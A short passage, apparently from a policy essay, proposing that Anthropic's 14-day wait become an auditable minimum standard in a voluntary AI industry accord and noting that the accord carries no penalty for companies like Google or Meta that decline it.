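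Anthropic's 14-day wait could serve as such a limit, and auditors could check it easily. The companies could add it to the minimum standards due in January, perhaps with a clause that lengthens the wait once four or five of them have adopted it. The accord would still have no penalty, and because it is voluntary, Google or Meta could refuse the wait and remain a signatory in good standing.
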